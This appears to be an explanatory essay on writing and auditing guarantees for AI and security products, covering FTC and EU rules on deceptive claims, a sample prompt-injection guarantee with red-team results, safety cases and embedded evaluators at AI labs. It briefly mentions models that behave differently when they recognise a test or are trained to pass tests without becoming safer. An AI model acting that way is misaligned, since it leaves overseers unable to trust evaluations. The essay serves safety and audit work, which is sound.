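> Text in your emails and files cannot add an action to the plan that the assistant makes from your request, but it can still make a summary false or change a detail such as where a payment goes. This statement covers version 3.0, for one user, with the email, file and payment tools we supply. It does not cover other companies' tools, requests from other AI agents, or the mode in which the assistant operates your screen. The protection holds against anyone who can send you an email or edit a file that the assistant reads, even if they know how the assistant works and try many times. It does not hold if you paste someone else's text into your request, because the assistant trusts everything in the request.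 The assistant asks you before it sends data or money to anyone not on your approved list. An attacker may still learn small amounts of information from signs such as whether a task fails. We are responsible for the software that carries out the plan and for labelling outside text correctly. You are responsible for your approved list and for checking the names, addresses and amounts we show you before you approve anything. In our latest test, 50 people who knew the design made 10,000 attempts to change a recipient or an amount, and the assistant went ahead without asking in 120 of them. This statement is wrong if outside text causes the assistant to take an action that was not in its plan.

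This version separates the guarantee from the test result. A more persuasive email might raise the count of 120, but it should not be able to add an action to the plan. A single added action would refute the guarantee.

### The US test for deception

In the United States, a company that exaggerates may also break the law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under a policy statement that the agency still applies (FTC, 1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

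The FTC presumes injury if people would have chosen differently had they known the truth, so it does not have to show that anyone suffered a leak. The plaintiffs in *Diaz v. Google* faced a harder task, because damages would have depended on violations that the judge considered difficult to establish.

If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. "Your data never leaves your device" is a risky slogan under this rule, because a reasonable user may take it as a promise of secrecy.

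The policy statement also warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline. A regulator could use this against a company that promises "no one" can read a message but explains the hardware risks in a white paper. No regulator appears to have brought such a case against the AI services that run on confidential hardware, and the outcome would be uncertain.

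Vague praise is legally safer for the company. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously, which probably covers "safe by design" on its own. But when a company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC did not excuse the phrase as harmless exaggeration, because it made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. Newsom's tweet was more specific, but the law covers business practices, so the law probably did not apply to a governor promoting a free public service.

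### Zoom's encryption claims

The FTC applied the test to an architectural claim in its case against the video-calling company Zoom. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) describes the allegations. Since at least June 2016, Zoom had told users that it could secure all meetings with end-to-end encryption, so that only the participants could decrypt them, but its servers kept keys that could have given the company access. Zoom also advertised 256-bit encryption keys but used 128-bit ones. It promised to move recordings to secure storage once a meeting had ended, but left them unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

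The encryption charge was about what Zoom was able to do, and the FTC did not need to show that any employee had listened to a meeting. The false claim about key length probably put few people at risk, because 128-bit encryption is still considered strong. But the claim was easy to disprove because it was precise.

Zoom settled without paying anything. The FTC finalised the order in January 2021 by three votes to two. The company had to set up a security programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years.

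### Claims about AI

The law firm DLA Piper, in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 against companies that exaggerated their use of AI or what it could do. Some were not about safety. For example, CFO Dive reports that Air AI settled in March 2026 over promises about earnings and refunds.

Evolv Technologies sold AI weapon scanners to schools, and in November 2024 the FTC alleged that it had falsely advertised that they would detect all weapons. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When the school made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts. It said that the FTC had not challenged "the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to the news site PYMNTS.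 That may be true, but an effective scanner can still miss some weapons, so its effectiveness would not justify a claim that it detects all of them.

Workado's claim failed because it was too broad. The company advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent tests on general text had found 53% accuracy, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained the model to work only on academic writing. The final order of August 2025 requires the company to have reliable evidence when it makes any such claim.

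Cox Media Group and two smaller firms exaggerated in the opposite direction, claiming to invade people's privacy more than they did. They told advertisers that they used AI to listen to conversations through smart devices, with consumers' consent. The FTC alleged in May 2026 that they were actually reselling email lists. It also rejected the argument that people had opted in by accepting an app's mandatory terms of service. The FTC (2026) finalised orders in August that require the firms to pay a total of $930,000.

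The FTC has also withdrawn from some AI enforcement. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing company, as Krawiec reports in *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The order concerned customers who might use the tool to write fake reviews, not how Rytr described its product, so setting it aside did not loosen the rules on false claims.

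In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies might be deceiving users if they secretly distort a model's answers for ideological purposes. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that ordinary errors would not break the law, but overstating how rarely a system makes them could. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* adds that companies could not rely on disclosures in fine print.

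Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". This is a serious objection to policing a model's opinions, but a weak one to checking a claim such as Workado's 98%. The consultation closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy Statement Addressing Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists no final version.

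On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The agency gave no further details.

### European rules

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits claims that are likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase, even if every stated fact is correct. It covers claims about a product's risks and the results of tests on it. Authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the company provides none. The directive protects only consumers, so a separate one covers misleading advertising to businesses.

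The EU's AI Act comes closer to prescribing what a defensible statement should contain, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. This would exclude most chatbots and messaging apps. Developers of high-risk systems must tell customers what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and which foreseeable circumstances could reduce them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027.

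The Cyber Resilience Act is broader and applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 2027, manufacturers must describe a product's security properties and any foreseeable circumstances that could create significant cybersecurity risks. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

"By design" also has a legal meaning in Europe. Troncoso and colleagues point out that data protection law requires developers to consider whether a system could achieve the same result with less data. A company that advertises a product as "private by design" may therefore be describing little more than its legal duty. In September 2026 the EU began prohibiting vague environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance, but it has no equivalent rule for "safe by design".

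### Would anyone read the long version?

Most people deciding whether to install an app will not read seven paragraphs about Bluetooth keys, so the most important exclusion should appear in the first few sentences, as it does in both rewritten claims. The FTC's idea of materiality helps identify that exclusion, which is the one most likely to change the reader's decision. For a contact-tracing app, it probably concerns what happens to people who report a positive test.

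The full version is for people who check claims on the public's behalf. AppCensus found the Android flaw because it had the time and skill to test phones. With a statement that other apps cannot read the identifiers, AppCensus and everyone else would have known what to test. School districts and hospitals could also use the full version when comparing products. Still, some users will ignore even a short warning, so a clear statement does not excuse a company from fixing a problem it could fix.

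### Would honest firms lose customers?

A company that admits its product's limits may lose business to a competitor that promises everything. In his dissent from the FTC's settlement with Zoom, Commissioner Rohit Chopra argued that deception had helped Zoom win customers from honest competitors. Small businesses often have no security staff, so they rely on what a seller tells them, and buyers' guides compared video services on their encryption. By late 2020, Zoom had nearly four times as many customers with ten or more employees as a year earlier. The pandemic must explain much of that growth, but Zoom kept all of it and paid no penalty. The FTC's majority replied that a settlement protected users immediately, whereas seeking more would have meant a long court case.

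The penalties in the AI cases have also been small. Air AI and its owners, for example, had to pay only $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because they could not afford more. The threat of FTC action alone is therefore unlikely to make candour the more profitable choice.

Large customers can ask every bidder for the same information, and seven of the eight most recent cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to other businesses. When every bidder is asked, one that leaves out its exclusions looks evasive, and one that lists them no longer looks uniquely risky. DP-3T's designers published their system's weaknesses in detail, and Google and Apple still built a very similar system. But Google and Apple were expert readers, while the public mostly heard the simpler promises. For products sold directly to consumers, a rule requiring every company to disclose the same things would protect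 honest firms better than voluntary disclosure.

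## How to audit a guarantee

A guarantee can list every exclusion and still be false. An audit is an attempt to find out, and it has six steps:

1. Fix the exact claim.
2. Check each assumption.
3. Attack the system with full knowledge of its design.
4. Confirm that the reviewed code is the code that runs.
5. Publish the findings and the limits of the work.
6. Repeat the audit when the system, its assumptions or its attackers change.

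The claim has to come first because otherwise people argue about it afterwards, as they did with InstaHide.

### The claim and its assumptions

The auditor should start from the claim as users read it, even if the company would rather have a narrower one checked. Meta's audits fell short of its "no one" promise because they did not cover physical attacks on the processors. Before testing starts, the company and the auditor should agree in writing on what result would refute the claim.

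Many claims about AI are too vague to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can cleanly verify or disprove what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of their systems. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants outsiders to investigate the open questions as scientists would. That makes sense for a subject as unsettled as loss of control. An architectural guarantee is narrower, so an auditor can usually propose a testable version and ask the company to adopt it. If the company rejects every testable version, the auditor can report that it made no testable claim.

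Next, the auditor finds out who controls each assumption and whether it holds. For example, *In-depth assessment* (Agterhoek and Leenaars, 2023) reports an independent review of Apple's exposure notification code, which the Dutch firm Radically Open Security carried out for the European Commission in March and April 2022. Only one official app in each country or region could use Apple's system. Apple enforced this limit by deciding which apps received the necessary permission, so the system's security depended on Apple's control of the App Store.

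The other assumption was about Apple's own code. The iPhone's internal barriers are designed to contain rogue apps and cannot make up for faults in the operating system. Its Bluetooth service processes data from strangers' devices, and researchers had found several faults in such services. Most users would probably accept both assumptions, but neither is about cryptography, so a reviewer who checked only the ciphers would have missed them.

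### Attacks by people who know the design

The people who attack the system should have its design documents and source code, and enough time and money to adapt to its defences. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the system resists old attacks. Tests of this kind made twelve defences against malicious prompts look much stronger than they were.

Auditors should report how many people took part, how long they worked, what they knew and what was off limits. Failed attempts are also worth describing, because a later reviewer can start from them and check that an update has not removed the protection that stopped them. For example, the reviewers of Apple's code considered whether someone could redirect a phone's uploads by altering a backup. They couldn't make this work, because restoring a backup turns exposure notifications off, and when the user turns notifications back on, the phone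 downloads its server settings again.

Outsiders often find what a hired team misses, so companies should also invite reports from anyone. This achieves little unless someone acts on the reports. Swiss officials received detailed warnings about false alerts and accepted the risk, and Google decided that the Android log flaw did not qualify for a reward under its bounty programme.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

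Suppose an auditor gives an AI assistant 300 tasks, picked at random from those that real users give it, and sees no dangerous mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials, and one that fails more often has a lower chance. After 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million.

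The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor tests in English and the customers write in Polish, the 1% limit does not apply to them. Simulated trials need further checks. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one model evaluates another system, the evidence is only as good as the evaluator's independence from that system and coverage of real conditions.

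An attacker deliberately violates the assumption that inputs are chosen at random. Suppose the assistant fails on one input in a billion. An audit of 300 random trials would have about a one in 3.3 million chance of finding the failure. But an attacker who works out which input causes it can make the assistant fail every time by sending that input, so running more random trials would not help much.

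*Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, describes a certification scheme that a working group proposed at a November 2025 seminar. Certifiers would define a system's tasks and possible harms, measure the probability of each harm, and keep the process up to date. The resulting badge would show users how risky the system is. The group suggested measuring these probabilities with AI agents that represent the target population. This would work well for accidents, but the group also wanted to certify protection against prompt injection, and an attacker's emails are not representative of the emails users normally receive. The badge would therefore need a separate result for attacks.

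When skilled attackers fail, the result shows that they did not find a way in with the time and knowledge they had. It can't be converted into a probability that the system is secure. Still, it is often the best evidence available, and it is stronger if several teams with different skills have tried. Only a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried, and only within the proof's assumptions. A single successful attack can disprove a guarantee, which is how Tramèr's team refuted a privacy bound.

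### The reviewed code and the running code

Auditors usually read source code, but a phone runs a compiled version, which is much harder for people to read. A clean review of the source is worth little if the compiled version was built from different code.

Apple's reviewers checked whether the published source matched the software running on iPhones. They compared the source with the compiled software in iOS 15.4, reverse-engineered the parts that did more than the source suggested, and observed the software running. They found that earlier source from Apple "did not match well with the code running on iPhones", so anyone auditing it would have examined a different program from the one on iPhones. The source available in April 2022 matched parts of iOS 15 very well but omitted large parts of the system.

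The published source referred to a security check, a function that decides whether an app is authorised, but omitted its code, so the reviewers had to work out what it did from the compiled version. A larger omission was Exposure Notifications Express, a mode that works without a health authority's app and uses an additional server to verify test results. The reviewers "stumbled upon it by chance", could examine only parts of it, and recommended a full audit.

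They also describe a permission that lets a program release a user's keys without asking the user. Nothing in the review suggests that anyone misused it. But the user's control over the keys depended on Apple granting that permission carefully, and an auditor should look for conditions like this.

Agterhoek and Leenaars reached a favourable verdict overall, reporting no clear way for an unauthorised outsider to obtain sensitive, identifying information. Their finding counts for more than a review of the source alone would, because they examined the software people were using. It does not cover the parts of Express they could not see. Apple may have added features without updating the published source, but the auditor has the same problem whatever the reason.

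Companies can make this step easier with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source into exactly the same file. Outsiders can then compare that file with the one a phone or server reports running, which they could not do for Meta's AI servers. Where this comparison is impossible, auditors should test the product itself, as AppCensus did when it found the Android logs.

### Safety cases

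An audit produces many separate findings, and someone has to show how they support the guarantee. One way to do this is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim goes at the top, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports each smaller claim. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

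For an AI assistant built like CaMeL, the main claim might be that text in emails cannot add an action to the assistant's plan. It would rest on three smaller claims:

- The model that writes the plan never receives text from emails. The evidence is a review of the code that assembles its input.
- The interpreter carries out only the steps in the plan. The evidence is a proof, or tests if no proof exists.
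- Customers are running the version that the auditors reviewed. The evidence is a comparison of the compiled files.

If someone then finds that another AI agent can pass email text to the planning model as a request, the top item on the list is false, and a reader can see at once that the main claim is no longer supported.

Critics object that the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed it. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. A partial remedy is to pay a separate team to write the best case against the safety claim.

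A safety case can also look thorough while its evidence is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on model use, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR was criticizing the argument, and the conclusion may still have been true. The main advantage of a written case is that reviewers can identify the weak step, as METR did here.

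Cotra's more basic doubt is that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests without making them safer. An argument built on such measurements could seem more rigorous than it is. This objection is strong for claims about a model's dispositions but weaker for most of the claims in the assistant example, which are about ordinary software that engineers know how to inspect.

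Finally, a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Even the Tamarin analysis of contact-tracing apps, which was much more rigorous than most safety cases, left out attacks on phones' clocks.

### Getting inside the company

Published code is not enough for some checks, such as those on Google's private AI service, which require access to the company's internal systems. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, similarly argues that examining a finished model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

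Until recently, evaluators relied mostly on what a company chose to show them. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic went further in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

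In November, OpenAI announced four assessors of its own, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the others have published their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding how AI models behave, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
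|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people on site | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Public findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

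These teams mostly study how models behave, but anyone auditing an architectural guarantee from inside a company would need similar terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. A few weeks may be enough to check one narrow guarantee, but not to find out whether it survives the next few releases.

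### Independence without payment

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to use them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

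The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law gives bank supervisors powers that a bank cannot take away. METR can criticise Anthropic in public but cannot make it change anything. Gyges is less convincing if the charge is that METR will approve whatever Anthropic does, since METR had already rejected the argument in the February report.

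Independence can still weaken in less visible ways. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four AI developers, METR admits that its wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected its process and how hard it resisted redactions. Even an unpaid evaluator faces this pressure, because it needs the companies to grant it access again. The companies also choose their evaluators, as Reuters notes in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), and could replace a difficult one with a friendlier one.

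### Publishing the result

Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported a month later that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. The information a company most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is.

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't fully check the conclusions,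 but they know roughly how much evidence is missing. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, and every audit contract should include such a right.

Access can also reveal what a public statement leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning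 threshold. The public statement may have been true, but its readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

Companies have less reason to redact an audit of an architectural guarantee because, by Kerckhoffs's principle, describing the design should do no harm. A company may reasonably withhold a fault, but only until engineers have fixed it. The European Commission's review of Apple's code is marked confidential, and its final version is dated almost nine months after the testing ended. It is public now, but it was of little use to someone deciding in 2022 whether to turn the feature on.

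Confidential access carries a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. Companies are therefore right to ask evaluators for strong security, which is separate from controlling what evaluators conclude.

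### When to audit again

An audit result applies to one version of a system, under the conditions at the time of the audit. Apple added Exposure Notifications Express after releasing its original system, so a review of the original could not have covered it. Conditions can also change while the software stays the same, as when researchers published the 2025 attacks on confidential computing hardware.

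Attackers also improve. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had withstood two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

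The review process arguably worked, since it exposed HAWK's weakness before anyone had deployed it. But HAWK was just as weak before those 60 hours. The two years of review had shown only what human experts could find with the tools they had, and many systems now in use have only that kind of evidence. Auditors can use the same AI models as attackers, which should make repeat audits cheaper. An audit done only by people is now a good candidate for repetition.

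The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits will therefore not depend on a company's goodwill. Their usefulness will depend on what they cover and how much auditors can publish. There are still no agreed standards for such reviews, and some experts told Reuters that without standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

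Yearly audits are slow compared with attackers who can find a serious weakness in 60 hours. Companies should give each audit an expiry date and commission a new audit sooner if they change the system, an assumption fails, or attackers gain access to a much more capable AI model.
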